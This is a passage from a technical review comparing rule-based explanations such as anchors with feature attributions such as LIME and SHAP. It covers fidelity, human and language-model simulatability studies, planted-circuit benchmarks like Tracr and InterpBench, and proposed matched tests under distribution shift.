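On familiar price questions, the probe scored higher than counterfactual simulation (0.955 against 0.907). When the currency changed, the probe's score fell to 0.627, while counterfactual simulation scored 0.856. The probe probably relied partly on features that correlated with correct answers only in familiar prompts. Counterfactual simulation was the best method in eight of the ten tests with changed prompts.

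This supports the case for rules. The rule for the price question always gives the correct answer, so predicting when the model is right also predicts when it agrees with the rule. You can't tell from the rule alone whether the network is following it on a given input, so Huang and colleagues had to look inside the network.

The method also needs a rule to start from, and the researchers knew only a small part of how the model answers multiple-choice exams, which cover subjects from law to algebra. On familiar exam questions, confidence was a slightly better predictor than counterfactual simulation (0.810 against 0.785). With distracting text, counterfactual simulation was better by a small margin.

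## Whether people predict a model better from rules or from weights

Many of the fidelity figures so far came from computers, which apply a rule or a weighted sum without mistakes. People may forget a condition, add up weights wrongly or use a rule where it doesn't apply. Simulatability is how well a person can predict a model's output on new inputs after seeing explanations. It tests generalisation because the person has to apply what they learned from the explained inputs to other inputs.

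The test only works if the explained inputs and the test inputs are different. A LIME explanation can include a predicted probability, so anyone who sees the explanation for a test input can read the answer from it. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, point out that three earlier studies had this flaw. They describe two kinds of test. In a forward test, people study explanations of some inputs and then predict the model's output for others. In a counterfactual test, they see an input, the model's output and an explanation, and then predict the output for an edited version of that input.

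### Predicting with the option to say "I don't know"

Ribeiro and colleagues ran a forward test of anchors and LIME with 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine-learning course. In two tasks, which used the income and reoffending data, each student looked through ten of the model's predictions without explanations, then predicted its output for ten random people. They predicted ten more after seeing one explanation and another ten after seeing a second. Students who saw anchors for one dataset saw LIME for the other. In two other tasks, students predicted how a model would answer questions about a photograph, before and after seeing an explanation.

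The students were told to predict only when very confident and otherwise to choose "I don't know". Precision is the share of their predictions that were right, and coverage is the share of questions for which they made a prediction. Each cell gives precision (%), coverage (%) and seconds per prediction.

| Explanations seen | Income | Reoffending | First photograph | Second photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
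| None | 54.8 / 79.6 / 29.8 | 83.1 / 63.5 / 35.7 | 61.5 / 39.8 / 18.7 | 68.4 / 30.8 / 13.9 |
| One LIME | 68.3 / 89.2 / 28.5 | 98.1 / 55.4 / 24.6 | 57.5 / 71.5 / 8.6 | 76.3 / 54.2 / 11.1 |
| One anchor | 100.0 / 43.1 / 13.0 | 97.8 / 24.6 / 14.4 | 93.0 / 31.9 / 5.4 | 98.9 / 27.3 / 3.7 |
| Two LIME | 89.9 / 78.5 / 37.8 | 72.9 / 63.1 / 24.4 | | |
| Two anchors | 87.4 / 62.3 / 10.5 | 95.8 / 45.4 / 19.2 | | |

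Students' predictions had a precision of at least 93% in five of the six cases with anchors, while with LIME precision ranged from 57.5% to 98.1%. On the first photograph, the LIME explanation made students more confident without helping them understand the model. They answered far more questions than they had without an explanation, but slightly less accurately.

Anchors were also faster to use in every comparison, and several students said that applying a rule was easier than combining LIME's weights. In a poll, 21 of the 26 students preferred anchors. An anchor can be as simple as a single word. For a photograph of a dog, one question-answering model had the anchor "What", because it answered "dog" to almost any question containing that word, including "What floor is featured in this picture?"

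The samples were small, though. The coverage figures for income and reoffending are consistent with 13 students per type of explanation, each answering ten questions. If so, the 97.8% precision for one anchor on reoffending is based on about 32 predictions.

### Predicting every time

Hase and Bansal recruited 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics, and excluded three. They tested five kinds of explanation on two tasks: judging whether a sentence from a film review is positive, and predicting income from census data. Besides LIME and anchors, they tested prototypes, which show the most similar example a network has learned, and decision-boundary explanations, which show a series of edits that flips the output. The fifth kind combined these four.

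In the forward test, participants studied 16 examples of the model's predictions and then predicted its output for 16 or 32 new inputs. They then studied the same examples again with explanations and predicted the same new inputs again. They couldn't look back at the examples while predicting. In the counterfactual test, participants predicted the model's outputs for edited inputs twice, first without explanations of the original inputs and then with those explanations in view.

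Participants had to make a prediction for every input, and the model was wrong on half of the inputs in the forward test. The income network was about 83% accurate, so on an ordinary sample, someone who knew the correct answers could have predicted its output about 83% of the time without understanding the network. On this balanced sample, the same person would score 50%.

The table shows the change in accuracy after explanations, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals. It combines the forward and counterfactual tests.

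| Explanation | Film reviews (62.7% before) | Income (70.7% before) |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 (−8.6 to 10.6) | +11.3 (2.4 to 20.1) |
| Anchors | +1.7 (−7.7 to 11.1) | +5.0 (−3.6 to 13.6) |
| Prototype | +3.7 (−6.0 to 13.4) | +1.7 (−8.4 to 11.8) |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 (−15.2 to 11.3) | +5.3 (−4.8 to 15.4) |
| All four combined | +3.8 (−7.3 to 14.9) | +0.3 (−10.0 to 10.6) |

LIME on the income data is the only clear improvement in the table, though prototypes also helped in the counterfactual test, by 9.5 points, when Hase and Bansal grouped the results by type of test instead. LIME's improvement doesn't show that it is better than anchors. The difference between them on income is 6.2 points, with a margin of error of about 12 points if we treat the two estimates as independent. Even if no explanation had any effect, there would be roughly a 13% chance that at least one of the ten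 comparisons would give a result as strong as LIME's (p = 0.014).

Practice could also account for part of any gain, since participants saw the same material twice. Hase and Bansal attribute the gains to the explanations alone, but they had no group that repeated the test without explanations.

Participants also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed why the model made its prediction. On the income data, the combined explanations averaged 5.10, slightly below LIME's 5.36, although they raised accuracy by only 0.3 points. A rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.6 and +5.3 points on the income data and between −2.9 and +5.2 points on film reviews. Both ranges include zero, so the data don't show a link between ratings and accuracy, though a modest one is possible.

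*Features of Explainability* (2022) reports a similar mismatch among 127 people who predicted a simple system's decisions. They were more satisfied with counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have changed a decision, than with causal ones, but predicted no better with them. In the loan study *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), 12 participants called rule-based explanations useful and eight said the same of feature-based ones. Given that mismatch, these comments don't show which kind would help people predict the model.

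### Why the two studies disagree

The option to abstain probably explains much of the disagreement. If the students in the Anchors study had tossed a coin each time they chose "I don't know", their accuracy would have been roughly precision × coverage, plus half the share of questions they left unanswered.

| | Income, one explanation | Income, two | Reoffending, one | Reoffending, two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
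| LIME | 66% | 81% | 77% | 64% |
| Anchors | 72% | 73% | 62% | 71% |

Anchors lead in two cases and LIME in the other two. So the clear advantage of anchors in the original study came largely from showing students when not to answer, which Hase and Bansal's design gave no credit for. The better design depends on how the explanation will be used. A doctor who can order another test benefits from knowing when a rule doesn't apply, while someone who must always act needs an explanation that helps every time.

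The choice of explained examples may matter too, because a single anchor usually covers few inputs. In *Nothing Else Matters* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), two anchors chosen for their coverage applied to 65% of inputs for an income model and 81% for a hospital readmissions model. Hase and Bansal didn't choose examples this way, because prototypes and decision-boundary explanations have no comparable measure of coverage. They accept that LIME and anchors might have done better in the forward test with examples chosen for coverage. However, Ribeiro and colleagues don't mention using coverage to choose the explanations in their user study, so the choice of examples may not account for the difference between the two results.

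Memory is another possible cause. In the forward test, Hase and Bansal's participants had to remember what they had learned from 16 explanations, and some found this difficult. The students in the Anchors study had only one or two to remember. Anchors raised accuracy by 0.9 points in the forward test, where the explanations were out of sight, and by 5.7 points in the counterfactual test, where they were visible. LIME's gains were about the same in both (5.7 and 5.3). This fits the idea that people need to see a rule to check its conditions, but all four intervals include zero.

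The participants' backgrounds seem less important. Both groups were students with some technical training, and Hase and Bansal screened theirs to make sure they understood the explanations and the test. Neither study shows how well loan applicants or patients would do.

### Working through a whole model by hand

Rules may appeal to people largely because they are easy to apply. Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, tested this by giving 1,000 people complete models to work through. For a decision tree, participants followed a series of yes/no questions, so each path was a rule. For a logistic regression, they multiplied each input by a weight, added up the results and converted the total into a probability. For a small neural network with three hidden units per layer, they had to do several rounds of the same arithmetic.

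The inputs had names such as "a" and "b", so participants could not guess the output from general knowledge. After calculating one output, they had to say what the model would predict if one input changed slightly. For the logistic regression and the network, they could see their earlier calculations but had no blanks for redoing them. The table covers the 930 people who passed an attention check and said they had tried to answer correctly.

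| Model | First output correct | Output after a change correct | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

After a change, people predicted the neural network about as well as they would by guessing, which would give 50% on either question. For the trees, accuracy fell as the number of steps increased, which suggests that long rules lose some of their advantage. Slack and colleagues also cite six experiments on rule sets, with 900 participants in total, in which more complicated rules took longer to use but had no significant effect on accuracy.

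This is good evidence that people can apply rules more reliably than weights when they can see the whole model. But a complete tree covers every input, whereas an anchor or a shortened rule list doesn't. The participants also didn't have to infer from a few explanations how the model would treat other inputs, which is the harder part of the forward test.

### Language models as the predictors

User studies are slow and expensive, so researchers increasingly use another model to make the predictions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) trains two models to imitate the one being explained, one with explanations and one without, and calculates

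Sim = ACC(AM(D), Y′) − ACC(AM_O(D), Y′)

AM is the model trained with explanations, AM_O is the one trained without them, and Y′ is the explained model's outputs on data D. If AM agrees with those outputs 85% of the time and AM_O 80%, the explanations score five points. The paper treats this score as a guide to how useful people would find the explanations, citing a positive correlation between the two. Hase and Bansal's ratings give some reason to doubt that link.

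Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, used GPT-5-mini to predict how three small language models would answer questions about a passage. They gave GPT-5-mini a model's answer to one question, with or without an explanation, and had it predict that model's answer to another question about the same passage. The table shows how much each kind of explanation increased the share of exactly correct predictions, as a range across the three models.

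| Explanation of the first answer | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Sentence with the highest attribution | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| Words with the highest attribution | −1.1 to 0.6 |
| Both the sentence and the words | 8.1 to 8.9 |
| Reason the model gave after answering | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| Step-by-step reasoning before answering | 18.4 to 24.0 |

Whether attributions helped depended on the size of the unit of text. A single word gave too little context, and adding important words to the sentence made the explanation less useful. Step-by-step reasoning helped most, but much of its information was about the passage rather than the model. Reasoning written by the Llama model improved predictions of Llama's own answers by 24.0 points, but it also improved predictions of the other two models' answers by an average of 18.2 points.

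A language model can also ignore the explanations and do the task itself. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) tested LIME attributions, written reasons and concepts (patterns in a model's internal activity, described in words) with four language models as predictors. For three of the four, explanations produced only small gains. On several datasets, a predictor that saw only the task description and the category names matched the explained model more than 70% of the time. The explained model was wrong on half of the test inputs, so always giving the correct answer would have scored 50%. To score above 70%, the predictors must have made many of the same mistakes without seeing an explanation.

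Replacing the category names with neutral labels such as "Class_1" prevents this shortcut but creates another. Poché and colleagues added an "explanation" that only named the category behind each label, and it scored higher than every real concept method despite containing no information about how the model worked. Real explanations helped most clearly on a task with easily confused categories, such as anger and annoyance, where the predictors couldn't do as well by solving the task themselves.

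Neither Hong and Roth nor Poché and colleagues tested if-then rules, so their results don't show whether language models would predict better from rules than from attributions. Hong and Roth also don't establish how closely a language model's predictions match the predictions people would make from the same explanation.

### When people fail with a correct explanation

A person's wrong prediction doesn't prove that the explanation was wrong. One of Hase and Bansal's test sentences was "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events", which the model classified as positive. The anchor was the word "bittersweet". Participants had to predict the output for an edited version that began "A teary film" and also differed in two later words. The model classified this version as negative. The anchor didn't apply to the edited version, which no longer contained "bittersweet", but it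 could still have been correct about every sentence that did. Someone who used the anchor properly would have said "I don't know", which the test didn't allow.

An even clearer case comes from Slack and colleagues, who gave participants all of a neural network's weights. The weights describe the network exactly, yet 40% of participants got the first output wrong because the calculation was hard to do by hand.

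People can also predict a model's output correctly with a poor explanation. For example, if the model is usually right, they can work out the correct answer themselves and predict that. Hase and Bansal's sample, balanced between correct and incorrect outputs, limits this, but it makes the test less like ordinary use, where most models aren't wrong half the time.

These studies also provide little evidence about distribution shift. The students in the Anchors study made their income and reoffending predictions for random people from the same datasets as the explained examples. Hase and Bansal don't report separate results for the edited reviews that were unlike anything in the original data, such as one describing a film as "vibrant with devoid events". Nobody in either study predicted a model's behaviour for people from another state or hospital, where Lakkaraju and colleagues found that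 both rules and linear explanations lost fidelity.

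## Tests that would tell the two kinds of explanation apart

Most of the comparisons so far changed more than the form of the explanation. For example, MUSE and LIME also queried the network differently, and anchors, unlike LIME, showed students when not to answer. A fairer test would hold everything fixed except whether the explanation is a rule or a list of weights.

Such a test starts with one trained network and one set of inputs. Both methods get the same number of queries to the network, and each produces an explanation of a fixed length. A person or program then uses only that explanation to predict the network's output on inputs from a different distribution. That person or program must not have access to the network, because a new attribution for each input could reveal the network's output.

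Lakkaraju and colleagues came closest to this design when they explained the same networks with linear models and with rules. To keep the explanations similar in size, they used K local models for each of LIME, SHAP and the methods that fit several models, and K outer rules for MUSE, whose rules have two levels. This matches the number of parts but not their length, since a linear model with 20 weights and a rule with three conditions could each count as one part. A stricter test would count every weight and every condition.

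The experimenters must also decide how to turn a list of attributions into a prediction. LIME's weighted sum works on any input, but SHAP's values are harder to apply to a new one. The experimenters could treat Anna's −0.5 for having no home as a fixed penalty, or convert it back into the weight of 1. These readings can give different predictions for the next applicant, so the experimenters should choose one before they see any results.

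### Fixing the score in advance

Suppose we test both explanations on 1,000 new inputs. The rules apply to 300 of them and match the network on 285 (95%). For the other 700 we use a simple guess, such as the network's most common output, which matches on 420 (60%), for a total of 705. The attributions give a prediction for every input and match the network on 750.

| | Predictions made | Right | Wrong | Precision |
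|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 300 | 285 | 15 | 95% |
| Rules, then the guess | 1,000 | 705 | 295 | 70.5% |
| Attributions | 1,000 | 750 | 250 | 75% |

The rules do better on precision but worse on the total, so anyone who chooses the measure after seeing these results can also choose which kind of explanation appears better.

Which explanation scores better depends on how heavily wrong predictions are penalised. If a right prediction earns one point, making no prediction earns zero, and a wrong prediction loses c points, the rules alone score 285 − 15c and the attributions score 750 − 250c. The scores are equal when c is about 2, and the rules score higher when c is larger.

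The total of 705 also depends heavily on the guess, which isn't part of the rules. If the guess were right on 70% of the remaining inputs, the total would be 775 and the rules would score higher than the attributions. A shift in the mix of outputs could cause that without any change to either explanation. It would therefore help to report how often the attributions are right on the 300 inputs that the rules cover. If they are also right on 285 of those, the rules have no advantage even where they apply.

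### Whether the same explanation means the same output

Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, propose two measures that apply to many kinds of explanation. Let f be the model, e(x) the explanation of its output for input x, and x′ another input drawn at random from the population of interest:

consistency at x = Prob(f(x′) = f(x), given that e(x′) = e(x))

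sufficiency at x = Prob(f(x′) = f(x), given that e(x) applies to x′)

Their example is a model that labels photographs by habitat, and a method that explains the label "savannah" by "contains a zebra". Consistency is the share of photographs with that explanation that the model labels "savannah". Sufficiency is the share of all photographs containing a zebra that the model labels "savannah", including any that the method explains by "contains a baobab tree" instead.

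Consistency and sufficiency can differ for the same rule. In census data, the Anchors method explained the predicted income of a 38-year-old farm worker with a rule that it also gave for 2,363 other people. The model predicted an income of no more than $50,000 for all of them, so the rule's consistency was 100%. But the rule's conditions held for 7,438 people, and the model made that prediction for only 7,049 of them, so its sufficiency was 95%. For anchors, sufficiency is the same as precision on the chosen population, and it is more useful than consistency for someone who wants to apply a rule to people whose predictions haven't been explained.

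Dasgupta and colleagues focus on consistency for LIME and SHAP, because it is unclear which other inputs an attribution applies to. They prove that SHAP is perfectly consistent. Its values add up to the model's output minus a constant, so two inputs with the same values must have the same output. But computing SHAP values for a new input requires running the network, so even perfect consistency doesn't help anyone predict the output without running it. A high consistency score therefore can't replace the matched test.

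Both measures also depend on the population. Dasgupta and colleagues split the census records into two populations, one containing most of the lower-income people and the other most of the higher-income people. Of the four methods they tested, anchors had the highest consistency in the lower-income population (0.934), and SHAP with rounded values had the highest in the higher-income population (0.885).

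The anchors figure is less impressive than it looks. About three quarters of the people in this dataset earn no more than $50,000, so people at that income level would make up roughly 90% of the lower-income population and half of the other population. If the model's outputs are split the same way, a method that gives everyone the same explanation would have a consistency of about 0.83 in the lower-income population and 0.50 in the other.

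Estimating these measures takes many inputs, because an explanation that appears only once can't be compared with anything. Dasgupta and colleagues count such cases as zero. Without rounding, SHAP's estimated consistency was at most 0.03 on six datasets, although its true value is 1. Even a decision tree that served as its own explanation needed 4,300 records for its estimate to reach 0.9, because it had 2,048 possible paths. A test of long explanations on shifted inputs may need more data than is available in the new setting.

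### Programs in place of human readers

Experimenters could have people make the predictions, but a program lets them compare far more explanations. Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, train a model, which they call an agent, on the information a participant in a user study would see. When the task is to predict another model's output, each training example contains an input, its explanation and that output. They then measure the agent's accuracy on new examples. The human figures below come from Hase and Bansal's study.

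| Explanation | Agent, 16 training examples | Agent, 1,000 training examples | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 94.2% | 100% | 81.9% |
| Anchors | 89.2% | 93.7% | 75.8% |
| None | 82.3% | 88.7% | 70.7% |

The agents rank the explanations in the same order as the human averages, though the differences between the human averages are uncertain. But the agents received an explanation of every test input, so an agent could learn to recover the output by adding up LIME's weights. It may have scored perfectly only because the explanation contained the answer. In the matched test, an agent would have to study explanations of the original inputs and then predict outputs for shifted ones without new explanations.

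The agents' results did reflect a known weakness of SHAP when Chen and colleagues had them predict whether a model's output would rise if one feature increased. After 1,000 examples, agents were right 99.7% of the time with LIME, 64.9% with SHAP and 60.3% without an explanation. People were also more accurate with LIME (69.4%) than with SHAP (41.4%). This fits Bilodeau and colleagues' finding that SHAP is a poor guide to local changes. The comparison didn't include rules.

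### Networks with a known program inside

With an ordinary network, nobody knows the right explanation in advance. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem by building the network from the explanation. Its compiler translates a program written in RASP into the weights of a transformer. One such program calculates the share of tokens so far that are "x", so for the string "xacx" it outputs 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. In the compiled transformer, an MLP layer marks each "x" with a 1 and an attention head averages the marks.

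Experimenters could use common strings to extract rules and equally long attributions from such a transformer, then test both on rare strings. If the rules kept predicting the output while the attributions failed, that would favour rules, and the opposite result would favour attributions. All the strings must stay within the vocabulary and maximum length that the compiler built the transformer to handle.

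Testing on a network compiled from a program favours rules, because a compact program is guaranteed to exist. A fair set of tests would also include networks built to compute sums, such as one that outputs "yes" when at least four of ten conditions hold.

*Comparing Feature Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text Data* (2022) includes both types of model, although they are simple text classifiers rather than transformers. One classifier gives a positive output if a text contains "not" and "bad", or "very" and "good". LIME correctly identified the words that such classifiers use. Anchors left out a word once it occurred often enough in the text, probably because it tests a rule on copies of the text with randomly replaced words. If "very" occurs five times and each occurrence has a 50% chance of being replaced, at least one survives 97% of the time. A rule that requires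 only "good" can then reach the 95% target, but it will be wrong about later texts that contain "good" without "very".

On classifiers that add up word weights, LIME also captured more than anchors, which kept only the most important word. So attributions did better even when the planted model was a rule. But the fault is in how anchors sample texts, and another way of extracting rules might not share it. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) also points out that hand-written rule classifiers can test only methods that query a model from outside, because there is no trained network to inspect.

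Even in a model built with a known answer, the correct attributions depend on a convention, such as the choice of baseline. *XAI-Units* (2025) provides hand-built models with known attributions, usually calculated relative to a baseline of zero. Each feature's attribution also needs checking, because an explanation can get the total right and the shares wrong. *A Framework for Evaluating Post Hoc Feature-Additive Explainers* (Carmichael and Scheirer, 2021) reports such errors in tests of LIME, SHAP and other methods on models with known additive structure. If two features contribute 3 and 1 but the explanation gives 1 and 3, the total of 4 is still right, and the mistake appears only when a shift removes one feature and not the other.

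Researchers have tested both kinds of explanation on transformers with known programs built into them, but in separate studies. In *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, Thurnherr and Riesen (2024) trained a model to turn the weights of Tracr-compiled transformers back into programs. Over 70% of the programs it produced were functionally equivalent to the originals. This is encouraging for rules, but a compiled transformer is probably much easier to decompile than a trained one, because most of its weights are zero and none of its features are in superposition.

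*InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) provides 86 more realistic transformers with known circuits. During training, the researchers copy internal values from one input's processing into another's and penalise the network unless its output changes as the planted program requires. They also penalise it if copying values outside the circuit changes the output.

They then scored five methods of finding the circuit. ACDC, which tests connections by intervening on them, did significantly better than a simple gradient-based attribution method, but not significantly better than attributions based on integrated gradients. A weak attribution method could therefore make rules look better than they are, so a matched test should use a strong one.

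InterpBench's training keeps the parts outside the circuit from affecting the output, but only on inputs like those used for the task, as Gupta and colleagues acknowledge. On other inputs, such as those in a test of distribution shift, these parts may interfere, and the planted program may no longer describe the network. Experimenters should therefore score explanations against the network's actual outputs rather than the program's. The literature search found no study that ran rule extraction and attribution on the same planted transformers.

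### Agreement as the explanation grows

An explanation that lists a network's largest weights can be any length, so the result of a single comparison may depend on how many weights the list includes. A more informative test would run the network with only its k largest weights and plot its agreement with the full network as k grows. The same graph would show how well rule sets of the same length agree with the full network. If the advocates of rules are right, the curve for weights will rise slowly, and it will fall further under distribution shift than the curve for rules.

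The shape also depends on what the network computes. The table uses the earlier network, which outputs "yes" when at least four of ten equally weighted conditions hold. Each condition holds on half of all inputs, independently of the others. The rule set outputs "no" when no rule applies.

| Weights kept, or conditions available | Largest weights | Sound rules | Always "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 23% | 23% | 83% |
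| 8 | 81% | 29% | 83% |
| 10 | 100% | 29% | 83% |

Here, weights do better than rules of equal length, as we would expect for a network that adds up evidence. But always answering "yes" beats both explanations until we use at least nine weights. If each condition holds on only 10% of inputs, every weight reading and rule set in the table agrees with the network at least 98.7% of the time, because the answer is almost always "no". The graph should therefore show agreement separately for "yes" and "no" outputs.

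A different network would reverse the result, such as one that outputs "yes" when A and B hold, or when C and D hold. Two rules with four conditions in total reproduce this exactly, while the best choice of four weights and a threshold still gets one of the 16 input combinations wrong. That error matters little if all combinations are equally common, but it matters a lot if a shift in the data makes the missed combination frequent.

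Each existing benchmark provides half of the graph. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) compares methods of finding circuits in language models, and *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a competition based on it. The benchmark scores a method by the area under its faithfulness curve across circuit sizes, which rewards methods that find small circuits as well as accurate large ones. *NEUROLOGIC* (2025) compares rule extractors only with one another, by fidelity, number of clauses and clause length. The literature search found no graph with both curves.

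### Inputs on which the explanations disagree

Random test inputs can be a slow way to separate two good explanations. Suppose the rules and the feature attributions give the same prediction on 960 of 1,000 inputs. Only the other 40 can show which is better. On a yes/no task, exactly one of the two matches the network on each of those 40. If the rules match it on 30, their fidelity over all 1,000 inputs is only two percentage points higher, even though they were right in three quarters of the cases where the two explanations differed.

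Experimenters could instead edit inputs until the explanations give different predictions, then run the network on the edited inputs to see which prediction is correct. In the earlier hospital example, one patient with a fever but no raised marker would be enough to distinguish the fever rule from an explanation that uses the marker.

The test would favour whichever kind of explanation predicts correctly in more of the disagreements, provided the edits are realistic and don't come from the sampling method used for either explanation. An input that no rule covers shouldn't count as a disagreement, since the rules make no prediction there. The results also need weighting by how common each kind of input is, because an explanation could predict better on unusual inputs but worse on ordinary ones.

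Synthetic data makes realistic edits easier. In one image framework, researchers can remove the wings from an artificial bird and measure the change in the model's output without creating an unnatural picture. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues extend this framework to test attribution methods on other kinds of data.

Sometimes the two explanations make the same prediction for every edit, as Rule A and the weight reading based on wage and default do in the loan example. They are then the same explanation written in two notations, so neither can generalise better. The literature search did not cover experiments that edit inputs in this way, so some may exist.

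### Networks with known errors

If a network makes known mistakes on shifted inputs, people can't predict its outputs just by solving the task. Lakkaraju and colleagues cite medical data in which asthma seemed to make death from pneumonia less likely. A network trained on such records might rate pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk at a hospital where the pattern doesn't hold. A good explanation of the network must predict those wrong ratings, which a medically correct rule would not.

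The score should treat the errors separately. In the example below, the network is right on 700 of 1,000 shifted inputs.

| Explanation | Agreement where the network is right | Agreement where it is wrong | Overall fidelity | Average of the two shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives the correct answer | 100% | 0% | 70% | 50% |
| Partly describes the network | 75% | 55% | 69% | 65% |

Overall fidelity is slightly higher for the explanation that predicts none of the network's errors, another effect of the fidelity-accuracy dilemma, but the average is higher for the one that contains information about the network. Rules would do better on this test if they predicted more of the errors without losing much agreement on other cases, and the same standard applies to attributions.

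Huang and colleagues came close to this test by using a rule to predict which shifted prompts a language model would answer correctly, but they compared the rule with confidence scores and probes instead of attributions. Chen and colleagues planted a fault in the training data by replacing some high earners' ages with the average age. When agents were given 1,000 records at a time, they detected the fault 100% of the time with SHAP explanations, 75.9% with LIME explanations and 67.3% with the model's predictions alone. Chen and colleagues didn't test rules on this task, and noticing that a model has a fault is easier than predicting which outputs it affects. The literature search did not cover other comparisons based on known errors.

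### Random rules and other controls

Each test also needs controls that contain little or no explanation. The simplest is to predict the network's most common output every time. Another is to predict the network's output for the most similar input among those used to build the explanations. If neither rules nor attributions beat these controls on shifted inputs, a small gap between them is little evidence that one generalises better.

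A useful control for extracted rules is a set of random rules. Each would have a randomly chosen condition of the same length as an extracted rule's, and would predict the network's most common output among the inputs that condition covers. These could be hard to beat, because random rules with trained weights did well in Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez's comparison. If the extracted rules did no better than the random ones, that would suggest that most of their success came from the assigned outputs.

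Random numbers can serve as the control for attributions. When *OpenXAI* (2022) tested attributions on a logistic model, random ones put about half of all pairs of features in the right order, while gradient-based methods got every pair right. That perfect score is unsurprising, because the gradient of a logistic model directly reflects its weights. Showing which attribution methods are better would require a harder model.

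The literature search did not cover controls as a topic, but Dasgupta and colleagues tested one alongside both kinds of explanation. They trained a linear model on film reviews and compared anchors with a method that highlights the word with the largest weight. Their control always highlights the first word of the review.

| Explanation | Consistency | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Word with the largest weight | 0.69 | 0.71 |
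| Anchors | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| First word | 0.37 | 0.48 |
| All words | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Highlighting all the words scored zero because of how the measures treat explanations that never repeat, and the true values are 1. Among the other methods, choosing the largest weight beat anchors by 0.10 on sufficiency, and anchors beat choosing the first word by 0.13. This result favours reading weights, but the conditions did too, since the model was linear and the method could see its weights, while anchors could only query the model. The test reviews also came from the same dataset as the training reviews.

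Lakkaraju and colleagues' comparison under real shifts would benefit from a nearest-neighbour control. Several of the explanations used the local model of the nearest representative input, so some of their fidelity may come from choosing a similar input rather than from that model's weights or rules. Replacing each local model with the network's output for its representative input would show how much of the fidelity comes from that choice.
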